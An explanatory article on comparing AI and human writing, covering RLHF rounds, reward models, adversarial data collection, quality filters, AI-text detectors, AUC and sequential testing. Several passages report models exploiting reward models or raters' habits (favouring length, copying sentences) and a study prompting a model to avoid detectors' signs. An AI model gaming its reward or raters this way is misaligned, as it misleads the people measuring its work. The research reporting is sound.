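Suppose researchers run the baking comparison once a month, and the model's win rate rises from 45% in January to 52% in March. The model may have learned to write better replies, but the raters may also have got tired, or the researchers may have switched to easier questions. The researchers also looked at the result three times, which made them more likely to see an apparent improvement by chance. To interpret a series of rounds, they have to track changes in the model, the raters and the accumulated data separately.

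### How votes train the next model

The model usually changes because its developers train it on votes from earlier rounds. They first build a reward model, a program that reads a message and a reply and gives the reply a score. Training pushes the score of the reply that raters chose above the score of the one they rejected, by making this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(chosen reply's score − rejected reply's score)))

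The part inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater chooses one reply over the other. If the two sourdough replies score 1.2 and 0.4, the reward model gives the first a 69% chance. The loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the first reply and 1.17 if the rater chose the second.

The language model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Raters compare the adjusted model's replies, the developers train the next reward model on the raters' votes, and the process repeats. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

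OpenAI published an early version for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. A year later, in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters preferred summaries of Reddit posts by models trained on human preferences to the human reference summaries, and to summaries from much larger models that had only learned to imitate examples. The same models summarised news articles nearly as well as the human references, without extra training on news. The Reddit references were short summaries that people had added to their own posts, so they did not set a very high standard.

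In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the process weekly. They gave crowdworkers their best current model, added the new votes to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new language model. Models trained this way tend to give less varied replies, which would make the next votes less informative, so the researchers kept several versions in use at once.

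Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model that came out of these rounds to one trained on the first votes alone. But it also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on the same number drawn equally from three stages, with all other settings identical. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture, so replacing some of the first-stage votes with newer ones improved the model.

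Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to produce the assistant's side of some conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies about 57% of the time. The researchers caution that this result may not represent real-world tasks.

Meta collected comparisons from raters in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons and five successive versions of the models. Raters chose between two machine-written replies, with no human-written reply for reference.

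A model can also improve overall while getting worse at a particular task. The third version of Meta's model was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier ones. Meta had trained each version only on the best replies from the version immediately before it. It then added the best replies from all earlier versions, and reports that this fixed the problem.

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds and made the prompts harder as the model improved, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Harder prompts help with training because an improved model learns little from easy ones, but changing the prompts makes the rounds hard to compare. Suppose a model wins 55% of comparisons with human replies on easy prompts and 40% on hard ones. If the share of hard prompts rises from 20% to 60%, its win rate falls from 52% to 46% although the model hasn't changed. To measure progress, researchers therefore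 need a fixed set of prompts and human replies that they never use for training.

The benefit of further rounds may also shrink. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated the loop with a program in place of the human raters. The language model exploited the reward model's mistakes less with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. People are less consistent than a program, so the number of rounds before improvements level off may be different with real votes.

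### Why old votes say less about a new model

Suppose an early model answers baking questions in 10 or 50 words, and raters nearly always choose the 50-word reply. The reward model may learn to score longer replies higher. After training, the language model writes 600 words about a sourdough starter and gets an excellent score. No rater has compared a 50-word reply with a 600-word one, so the old votes don't show whether bakers would want the longer reply.

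One precaution is to keep the new model close to the old one. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = score − β × ln(new model's probability of the reply / old model's probability of the reply)

A reply loses points if the new model is much more likely to write it than the old model was, and β sets the size of this penalty. The penalty keeps the new model's replies close to the kinds that raters have seen, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

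Votes can also be collected throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarising model using only votes on the original model's summaries. For another, they kept collecting votes during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Raters preferred the second model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time. On the style tasks, continuing to collect votes made no clear difference. With 5,000 comparisons each, the two approaches split the votes 50–50 for cheerful text and 52–48 for vivid description. Raters may have looked for the same few features throughout, such as happy words, in which case old votes would have remained useful.

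Votes on chat go out of date faster. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated training of chatbots meant to be engaging. Reward models trained on earlier batches predicted only about 55–60% of the choices in later batches of static chats, and 50–55% for interactive chats, which is close to chance. Adding the new batch to the training data improved these predictions substantially but improved predictions about older batches only a little. Preferences seem to have differed from batch to batch.

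Researchers can also reweight the old votes when they retrain the reward model, so that votes on a reply count for more if the new model is more likely than the old one to write it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this improved both summaries and chat. The method requires knowing how likely the old model was to write each reply. It also can't help with replies that the old model practically never wrote, such as the 600-word essay on sourdough, because there are no votes to reweight.

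A reward model can also become less accurate because the choices get harder. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on votes from each stage. It correctly predicted 74% of the choices between replies from the first models, 70% of those between replies that an early reward model had picked as better, and 67% of those between replies from the latest models. The final reward model had trained on votes from all three stages, so unfamiliar replies probably don't explain the drop. The later replies were better, and the differences between them were subtler.

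Over 14 batches of Meta's votes, raters increasingly said that the reply they chose was only negligibly better, or that they were unsure. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of choices when raters had called one reply significantly better, but only 54.7% of these near ties. As a model approaches parity with human writers, comparing their replies becomes harder in the same way, so later rounds usually need more votes.

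### Twenty rounds of trying to fool a model

Most projects run only a few rounds and rarely compare the alternatives side by side. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) compared them over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. A model had to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, a task with right answers instead of preferences. To make rapid progress possible, the researchers used only ten paragraphs, on subjects such as yellow fever and Michael Faraday's childhood.

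In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences under each of three conditions. One group saw no model. Another saw the answers of a fixed model and earned a bonus for every sentence it got wrong. A third group had the same incentive, but Wallace and colleagues retrained its model after every round on all the sentences collected so far. Other workers checked the answers and removed unclear sentences. Of the 11,000 sentences written in each condition, 7,684 remained after this check in the group without a model, 7,102 in the group with the fixed model and 6,911 in the group with the updated one.

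Wallace and colleagues then trained models on each collection and tested them on about 1,000 sentences written by experts who had not been trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, the sentences written without a model produced the best results. After that their benefit levelled off, while the sentences written against a model kept helping. After 20 rounds on ten paragraphs, the updated-model sentences had produced the best model, which answered 84.4% correctly. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on sentences written without a model, which implies that the latter answered about 79% correctly. The model trained on the fixed-model sentences scored between the two. People scored 93.2%, about nine percentage points above the best model.

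People who face an improving model have to keep finding new ways to fool it. Their sentences were longer (12.1 words on average instead of 10.1) and more varied, and the grammar became more complex from round to round. The sentences also contained fewer accidental clues to the answer. A program that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, could guess 75.4% of the answers in the collection written without a model and 69.7% in the updated-model collection. Varied and difficult examples are hard to learn from when there are only a few, which probably explains the slow start.

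The advantage also appeared in a newer model that the workers had not tried to fool. Trained on the three collections, it scored 83.1%, 84.6% and 85.8%, in the same order as before. But on two existing tests with other texts, all three collections gave similar results, so the advantage didn't extend beyond the ten paragraphs. Each updated-model sentence also cost about twice as much, because workers took longer to write and check it.

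This suggests that ordinary forum questions are good enough for two or three rounds of blind comparison. In a longer series, it may help to let people write questions that the current model handles badly, as long as the researchers leave those questions out of the win rate. A model will lose more often on questions chosen to be hard for it.

### Classifiers that learn every round

A classifier that developers retrain each round can keep up with the model, unlike a static one. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech in *Learning from the Worst*. In each of four rounds, trained annotators wrote about 10,000 entries, many designed to trick the current classifier, and the researchers then retrained it. Its accuracy on a separate set of test cases rose from 60% to 95%.

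The annotators also developed habits. In the second round, some repeated the same sentence, changing only the name of the group, and the next classifier easily learned to recognise the pattern. When Vidgen and colleagues tested the classifier on entries by annotators whose work it hadn't trained on, its performance fell substantially, because it had partly learned how a small group of people wrote. The researchers banned these templates and from then on reserved some annotators' work for testing.

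Another program can take over the job of fooling the classifier. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that had to distinguish people's replies on Reddit from a machine's. Each turn began with an attack, in which a language model trained on the classifier's scores until the classifier's accuracy fell below a lower threshold. In the defence, the classifier trained on the new replies until its accuracy rose above an upper threshold. The game ended once the classifier had stayed above the upper threshold for several turns in a row, which took about 30 turns. Its accuracy remained above 75%.

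In early turns, the language model fooled the classifier with nonsense. At turn 5, when asked why anything exists, the model replied with lines such as "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". The classifier had not been trained on anything similar and labeled the reply as human. By turn 40, the replies read more like those of a real but confused Reddit user.

Gao and colleagues kept the replies from every earlier round in the classifier's training data, and its accuracy against the most successful attacker was 85%. A version trained only against the latest attacker got worse at detecting earlier ones, and its accuracy on the same test was 41%. A classifier trained once, with no repeated rounds, reached 52%. Retraining gave only partial protection against new models. When GPT-3 wrote its replies with some randomness, the retrained classifier identified 63% correctly, compared with 46% for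 the one trained once.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a similar classifier, called a discriminator, to improve the language model. The discriminator learns to tell human examples from the model's output while the model is training. The model's reward is its task score multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is that a person wrote the text. If a habit becomes unusually common in the model's output, the discriminator learns to detect it, and the reward for text containing it falls.

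Damani and colleagues retrained the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch fell below 80%, because they had to keep it from getting too good. If the discriminator gives every reply a near-certain probability of being machine-written, all replies receive almost no reward, and the rewards no longer show which replies were slightly more human. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, needed their classifier to be as hard to fool as possible, so they trained it until it passed the threshold. Damani and colleagues took half of the discriminator's machine-written examples from recent output and half from the whole history of training, again to prevent forgetting.

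On stories written for Reddit prompts, this training raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, which is still far from parity. GPT-5.5 chose the winners. Training on an automated judge's preferences alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones. The discriminator kept the stories more varied and closer to human writing. It worked badly on the full text because it mostly judged by length, so Damani and colleagues gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead.

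Both classifiers make detection judgments, so a dull human reply can score as well as a good one.

### Do raters learn, and do they tire?

Feedback helps people recognise machine text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Czech readers saw pairs of texts and guessed which one a machine had written. A randomly chosen group found out after each pair whether they were right. These readers became more accurate and better at judging how sure they should be. Readers without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

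Raters in a blind comparison normally get no feedback on their votes, so several rounds of voting may teach them little about spotting the machine. They can still learn in other ways, such as by using chatbots at home between rounds. Wallace and colleagues' crowdworkers learned quickly because they could see a model's answers. Each wrote ten sentences about the same paragraph and saw the model's answer after every one. The researchers chose this arrangement because it helped workers understand the model, and found that it produced harder sentences.

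If raters learn to recognise the machine's replies, its win rate can change even if the model stays the same. In the Queneau experiment, GPT-4's version won 55.3% of the time when raters saw no names and 47.8% when they saw the correct names. Suppose none of the raters recognise the machine in the first round and 60% do by the fifth. If those who recognise it vote like the raters who saw the correct names, the win rate falls to 0.4 × 55.3% + 0.6 × 47.8% = 50.8%, and the model would seem to have lost its lead.

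Meta also found that its annotators worked more efficiently as they became familiar with the task, though their added speed could come from either skill or haste. Near ties became more common too. Meta attributes this to better replies, which is plausible, but tired raters who had stopped looking for small differences would produce the same pattern.

Tired raters cast more careless votes, which pull the win rate towards 50%, so a model that is behind can appear to be catching up. Researchers can check for fatigue by giving each rater the pairs in random order and comparing the first and last votes of each session. Random order makes the pairs equally hard on average at both ends, so if raters get obvious pairs wrong more often towards the end, they are probably tired. The time of day may also affect the quality of the work, so Wallace and colleagues collected the sentences for all three conditions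 at the same hours.

New raters in every round would avoid learning and fatigue, but each group has its own tastes. A better way to check for changes in judgment is to mix some pairs from the first round into every later one. Suppose the January model won 45% of its comparisons and the March model wins 50%. If the January model wins only 42% when its pairs are judged again in March, the March raters are three points harder on machine-written replies, so the model has improved by about eight points rather than five. Returning raters should not see the same pairs again, since they may remember their choices.

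The model can also adapt to its raters. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to test a model with the same people whose votes trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting their particular habits. In their summarisation experiments, for example, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, and raters preferred these summaries to the human reference summaries. But for news articles, raters didn't prefer them to a simple copy of the first three sentences. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspect that some looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. A win rate for each round should therefore come from a separate panel whose votes never enter the training data.

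### Testing after every round

Votes from several rounds can be added together if the model, the prompts and the way of choosing raters stay the same. The total grows, and the researchers may be tempted to test it after every round and stop as soon as the result is significant. If the model and the human are equally good and each test is at the 5% level, the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tests:

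| Tests on the growing total | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

These figures assume rounds of equal size. Five tests on separate votes would carry a 23% risk. The risk is lower here because each test includes the votes from all earlier rounds, so the results tend to be similar. If the developers release a new model every round, votes from different rounds should not be pooled, and the 23% risk applies when all five models are exactly as good as the human writers.

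A simple remedy is to require stronger evidence at each test. With five equally spaced tests, a limit of about 1.6% for each one keeps the overall risk at 5%. The researchers have to choose the number of tests in advance. They can stop early if the difference is large, but they need somewhat more votes than for a single test if it is small.

### Stopping as soon as the votes are clear

The statistician Abraham Wald went further in the 1940s with a test that allows researchers to check after every single vote. It compares two possibilities, for example that the model's true win rate is 50% or that it is 60%. A win is more likely if the true rate is 60%, and a loss is more likely if it is 50%. The test turns this into points:

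points for a win = ln(0.60 / 0.50) = +0.182

points for a loss = ln(0.40 / 0.50) = −0.223

The researchers start at zero and add the points for each vote. They leave out ties, so the two win rates refer to decided votes only. The limits at which they stop depend on the risks they accept. With a 5% risk of announcing 60% when the truth is 50%, and a 20% risk of the opposite mistake, the limits are:

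upper limit = ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77

lower limit = ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56

If the total reaches 2.77, the researchers conclude that the model wins 60% of the time. If it falls to −1.56, they conclude that the model wins 50% of the time. In between, they ask for another vote. Suppose the model has won 27 of 40 comparisons. The total is 27 × 0.182 − 13 × 0.223 = 2.02, so voting continues. Five more wins in a row bring it to 2.93, and the test stops after 45 votes. The test can stop after as few as 16 votes if the model wins them all, or seven if it loses them all.

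A test with a fixed number of votes and the same two risks needs about 153. (The 194 in the earlier table applies to a test that also looks for a human lead.) Wald's test usually needs fewer:

| True win rate | Average number of votes | Chance of concluding 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66 | 5% |
| 55% | 106 | 36% |
| 60% | 95 | 80% |

The averages are slightly too low, because the last vote usually pushes the total a little past the limit. Individual tests can also run much longer than average, especially if the true rate is near 55%, where wins and losses almost cancel out. Researchers with a limited budget therefore need to set a maximum number of votes in advance. The 55% row also shows that a verdict of 50% doesn't establish parity, since a model with a real five-point lead would get that verdict nearly two-thirds of the time.

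The calculation assumes independent votes, so each one should come from a different prompt and preferably a different rater. The model must also stay the same until the test stops. If the developers update it during the test, the researchers have to start again.

Early stopping also tends to inflate the observed win rate of models that pass, because a lucky streak can end the test early while an unlucky one prolongs it. A model that passes after 16 straight wins has an observed win rate of 100%, although its true rate may be 60%. To measure how far ahead a model is, researchers should estimate its win rate from a new batch of votes whose size they fix beforehand.

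## How does a classifier trained on bulk text differ from human raters?

A static classifier is trained once on labelled text and then needs no raters. To train one for the baking forum, researchers could collect 10,000 replies by people and 10,000 by language models, and label each with its source. A program turns every reply into a list of numbers that represent its words and style, then searches for the weights that best separate the two groups. Those weights are then used to give each new reply a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means the reply looks much more like the machine-written examples than the human ones.

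Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the classifier's score into a label. A reply that scores 0.8 is labelled machine-written if the cut-off is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. Raising the cut-off means fewer human-written replies are mislabelled as machine-written, but more machine-written replies are missed.

### The label decides what the score means

A classifier trained on labels for who wrote each text is a detector. One trained on labels for whether a text comes from a collection the developers trust is a quality filter, which AI companies use to choose training text for language models. A reply ranker is trained on pairs of replies to the same message, with each pair labeled by which reply got more upvotes.

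| | Question | Uses the message | With new models | Reasons | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Did a machine write this? | Usually not | Often less accurate until retrained | None | Very low |
| Quality filter | Does this resemble a chosen collection? | No | Any model can score well by copying the style | None | Very low |
| Reply ranker | Which reply would get more upvotes? | Yes | Unreliable if trained only on human replies | None | Very low |
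| Rater | Which reply is better? | Yes | Can judge an unfamiliar style | Can explain the choice | Often several dollars |

A typical detector scores a reply without using the message it answers, which is a serious handicap. It gives "Nope, it's just hungry" the same score whether the question was about sourdough or car insurance.

### What a quality filter rewards

Companies that train language models start from huge crawls of the web, much of which is junk. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how a filter picks the better part. Developers train a classifier to tell documents in a small trusted collection from ordinary web pages, score the crawl, and keep the highest-scoring fraction. If the classifier were perfect and had trained on equal numbers of both, its score would be:

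score = c / (c + w)

Here c is how common that kind of document is in the trusted collection, and w is how common it is on the web. A kind that is three times as common in the collection as on the web scores 0.75. So a document can score highly because it is rare on the web, not only because it is common in the collection.

Language models trained on the filtered text generally answered more test questions correctly, but they often got no better at predicting the text of the trusted collection. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter helps mainly by removing bad text. To test whether the score behaves like a scale of quality, they scrambled the words of some documents and found that models trained on cleaner text generally did better even on the more scrambled text. That pattern disappeared when they sorted text by the filter's score instead. Such a score is probably good at rejecting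 spam but much less good at choosing between two sensible answers.

The trusted collection can also be fairly ordinary. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a large training dataset built using a filter trained partly on high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, the Reddit forum whose top answers lost 69% of their comparisons with WebGPT. A second filter was trained on 400,000 documents, and the half labelled high quality included machine-written text.

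The choice of collection affects whose writing the classifier scores as good. GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to text that resembled news and Wikipedia. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that it favoured authors from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds, though these backgrounds explained only a small part of the variation in scores. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that quality filters favour structured text that is rich in knowledge, so social media comments get low scores whether people or models wrote them. The forum regular's two short sentences would probably get a low score too, even if they were all the baker needed.

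Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much style alone can change a classifier's score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. On FineWeb-Edu, a filter that rates educational value from 0 to 5, the average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on which of three filters they used, roughly 5–7% of the documents passed the usual cut-off of 3 only after rewriting. These figures are approximate because the rewriting model may have accidentally changed some content.

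Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had three students rate each of 100 documents using the filter's own criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the kind of language model that had supplied the filter's training labels. The gap may be smaller for typical documents, because the researchers had picked ones whose scores changed a lot after rewriting. Still, some of the filter's leniency seems to come from its labels, since a filter trained to reproduce them will also reproduce their mistakes.

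### What an upvote rewards

A reply ranker comes closest to a blind comparison because it learns from people's reactions to two replies to the same message. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced DialogRPT, an early set of rankers trained on 133 million pairs of Reddit replies. Separate rankers predicted upvotes, the number of direct replies, and how long the conversation would continue.

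Upvotes are a noisy label because early replies collect more of them than late ones, and a dull remark in a popular thread can get more than a good one that few people see. Gao and colleagues therefore paired only replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, and required a clear difference in votes. They trained the ranker much like a reward model, but with users' votes instead of paid raters' choices.

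Given the message "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the upvote ranker scored "Me too!" at 0.17 and an offer of a free textbook at 0.61. On new pairs of human replies, it picked the one with more upvotes 68% of the time. A program that used only length did so 53% of the time.

Predicting upvotes was a poor way to predict what raters would choose. Gao and colleagues had five people judge each of 1,000 pairs of machine replies. A weighted combination of the three rankers matched their preferences 63% of the time. Adding another classifier, which estimated how human-like a reply was, raised the figure to 79%. Reddit users had seldom voted on the kind of nonsense that chatbots produced in 2020, so the rankers could not reliably recognise it without the added classifier. The gain may be much smaller for today's models, whose replies are rarely nonsense.

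### A detector's AUC is a win rate

Developers usually report a detector's performance as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". Despite the name, it has a simple pairwise meaning:

AUC = share of pairs in which the machine's text scores higher + ½ × share of ties

The pairs match every machine text with every human text. Suppose three machine replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human replies score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The machine reply scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every machine text scores above every human one.

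A detector's AUC has the same formula as a win rate, but the machine's reply wins a comparison when the detector scores it as more machine-like than the human's. The AUC could therefore be 1 whether raters preferred the machine's reply every time or never.

The pairs also differ from those in a blind comparison. AUC is calculated by comparing each machine-written text with every human-written text in the test, whatever their subjects, so differences in topic or length can raise it. In *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026), a classifier had to distinguish people's personal writing, such as apologies and wedding vows, from imitations by language models. Its AUC was 0.95 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.93 for GPT-5.5. Further checks showed that it recognised Claude by style but GPT-5.5 mostly by length. Comparing texts of equal length would reveal this reliance on length.

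When people choose between two texts, their detection accuracy can be compared with a classifier's AUC. Wang and colleagues' annotators, who mostly judged pairs, averaged 87.6% accuracy, roughly equivalent to an AUC of 0.88. The texts in each pair usually had the same subject, so the annotators could rely less on topic than a detector can in an ordinary AUC calculation.

An AUC summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. In the small example above, a cut-off of 0.7 flags two of the three machine replies and none of the human ones. Lowering it to 0.3 flags all three machine replies but also one of the human replies.

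### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose researchers want to use old forum replies as human references but worry that chatbots wrote some of them. They run a detector on 10,000 replies, of which 5% are machine-written. The detector correctly flags 95% of the 500 machine-written replies, or 475, and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human replies, or 95. Of the 570 flagged replies, about 83% are machine-written.

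With a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags 475 human replies as well, and only half the flags are right. In general:

share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of machine texts, d is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of human texts it flags by mistake. With d at 95%, the result depends heavily on p:

| Machine texts in the collection | Flags that are right, 1% false alarms | Flags that are right, 5% false alarms |
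|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% |
| 5% | 83% | 50% |
| 1% | 49% | 16% |

Developers often test detectors on equal numbers of human and machine texts, as in the first row. The same detector will look much worse on a forum where machine text is rare. A blind comparison of one human and one machine reply is also always half machine text, so a rater's accuracy there doesn't show how well the same person would do on the open forum.

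The researchers can tolerate a few false alarms if they only want clean references, because they lose just 95 good replies out of 9,500. A forum moderator who used the same detector to ban everyone whose reply it flagged would do far more harm.

### Readers and detectors on the same texts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* provides the most detailed comparison of raters' preferences with detectors' scores. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Each excerpt had to imitate one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample passages by the author being imitated.

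The previous stage produced 150 pairs of human and machine excerpts. Next, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of three human excerpts, making another 90 pairs.

The raters were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. They chose which excerpt was better written and which better captured the author's style. For the question about style, they also saw the original passage. In total they made 10,920 judgments.

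The researchers ran the excerpts through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, with a cut-off of 0.9:

| | Prompted models | Models fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on quality, trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Win rate on quality, general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Win rate on style, trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Win rate on style, general readers | 51% | 80% |
| Machine texts flagged by Pangram | 97% | 3% |
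| Machine texts flagged by GPTZero | 91% | 0% |

The paper gives its main results as odds ratios, which divide the odds that a reader picks the machine's excerpt by the odds that a reader picks the human's. This makes the preferences look more extreme, because the ratio is the square of the machine's odds of winning. When trained writers judged the quality of the prompted excerpts, the odds ratio was 0.13, which means they picked the machine's excerpt about 27% of the time.

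After fine-tuning, the trained writers went from clearly rejecting the machine's excerpts to moderately preferring them, and the detectors went from flagging nearly all of them to flagging almost none. These parallel shifts don't establish that a detector is a good substitute for an expert reader. General readers already preferred the quality of the prompted excerpts when Pangram was flagging 97% of them, so a high detector score was not a sign of bad writing for those readers.

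The researchers also report that higher Pangram scores predicted fewer votes from the trained writers, but this largely repeats the finding that the writers preferred human excerpts. Pangram separated the prompted machine excerpts from the human ones almost perfectly, so its score mostly reflects whether a human or a machine wrote each excerpt. Moving from a score of 0 to 1 is estimated to multiply the odds by e^−2.01, or 0.13, the same as the odds ratio between human and machine. To show that writers dislike whatever Pangram detects, researchers would need machine texts with a wide range of scores. Clichés are one candidate, but they accounted for only 16.4% of the link.

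Fine-tuning may not explain the whole change between the two stages, because the first used three models and 50 authors, while the second used one model and 30 authors. The second stage had only 30 machine excerpts, and the error margins are probably too narrow because they allowed for repeated votes by the same reader but not for repeated votes on the same excerpt. However, the fine-tuned model won more than half the votes on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few lucky excerpts can't explain its lead.

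### What detectors pick up

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* gives a likely reason the detectors failed on the fine-tuned excerpts. A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds, much of it from the web. Developers then post-train this base model into an assistant that gives helpful, polished answers.

The researchers gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings from human-written essays, news articles, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations whose length was within 20% of the human original, so length couldn't reveal which text was human-written.

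| Detector | Base model's texts flagged | Post-trained model's texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

Machines wrote the texts in both columns, so the detectors were responding mostly to the style of an assistant. Fine-tuning on novels may remove much of that style. A low score is weak evidence that a person wrote a text, because text from a model that doesn't write like a chatbot can also score low.

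The base models' continuations also shared longer word sequences with a large collection of older web text, which suggests that they stayed closer to ordinary human phrasing. They weren't necessarily better, since the researchers had to discard some that had broken down and didn't ask readers which version they preferred. Post-training may well improve an answer about sourdough while making it easier to detect as machine-written.

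### Detectors against people who use chatbots a lot

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested human annotators and detectors on the same 300 articles. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and language models wrote the other half using the same headlines. The annotators saw one article at a time instead of a pair.

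In a study by Russell and colleagues, four annotators who didn't use language models for writing did little better than guessing. They correctly identified 57% of the machine-written articles but also mislabeled about half the human-written ones, and they were confident in their answers. Five others, who often wrote or edited with language models, did far better without any training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

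The table shows the share of machine-written articles that the experts and three of the detectors caught. In the hardest test, OpenAI's o1-pro received a guide to the signs the experts looked for, and instructions to avoid them.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding the signs | False alarms, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
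| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 77% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars (open source) | 100% | 60% | 73% | 7% | 1.3% |

Each figure for a single model is based on only 30 machine-written articles, so one article changes it by more than three percentage points. The false alarm rates are based on 150 human-written articles, so even the experts' record of no false alarms is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. At that rate, on a forum where 5% of the text is machine-written, more than a quarter of the texts they flagged would be human-written.

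Comparing five people's combined verdict with a single run of a detector also makes individual people look more accurate than they are. Individually, the experts caught between 59% and 97% of the machine-written articles, while Pangram caught 98%. One expert took slang and contractions as signs of a human author and missed every machine-written article in the hardest test. The other experts outvoted this one because they looked at different things, such as whether all the people quoted in an article sounded alike.

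The experts could also say why they suspected an article. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, and some of their reasons, such as a lack of originality, are hard to measure. A student accused of cheating can dispute a specific reason but not a score of 0.97. Knowing the experts' clues was evidently not enough to detect machine text reliably. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guide to those clues, its best version caught 78% of the machine-written articles but wrongly flagged 11% of the human-written ones.

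The experts were expensive. They earned $2 per article, but the total cost was $865 per expert, or nearly $3 per article, so a majority verdict from five experts cost about $14. Russell and colleagues accept that only automatic detectors are practical for tasks like moderating an online forum.

A good detector is often better than human raters at identifying who wrote a text, even when budget isn't a constraint. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and it should give the same text the same score twice, whereas people comparing replies to their own questions kept to their earlier choice only 68% of the time. It is also more accurate than most people, since ordinary raters are much closer to Russell and colleagues' four beginners than to their five experts. But its errors are consistent too, so a flaw in the detector affects every text it scores, while a rater's odd dislike affects only the pairs that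 person judges.

The two methods can work together. In the study of literary imitation, readers decided which excerpt was better and had to justify each choice in writing. The researchers used the detector Pangram to find readers whose justifications came from a chatbot, and left those readers out of the results.

### When a fixed classifier becomes the target

Detectors are less reliable when someone is trying to get text past them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has designed a public contest around this problem. Under the plan for its 2026 text challenge, published on NIST's *GenAI* site, some teams build text generators, others write the prompts, and a third group builds classifiers that estimate whether a machine wrote each text. NIST planned a trial run for September and October and had not set dates for the two main phases.

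A generator succeeds if the classifiers' AUC is 0.5 or less. It should also push up their Brier score, a measure of how far the estimates are from the truth:

Brier score = average of (estimate − truth)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the classifier's answer and the true label, which is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text. A classifier that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, so NIST counts a score of 0.25 or more as a success for the generator.

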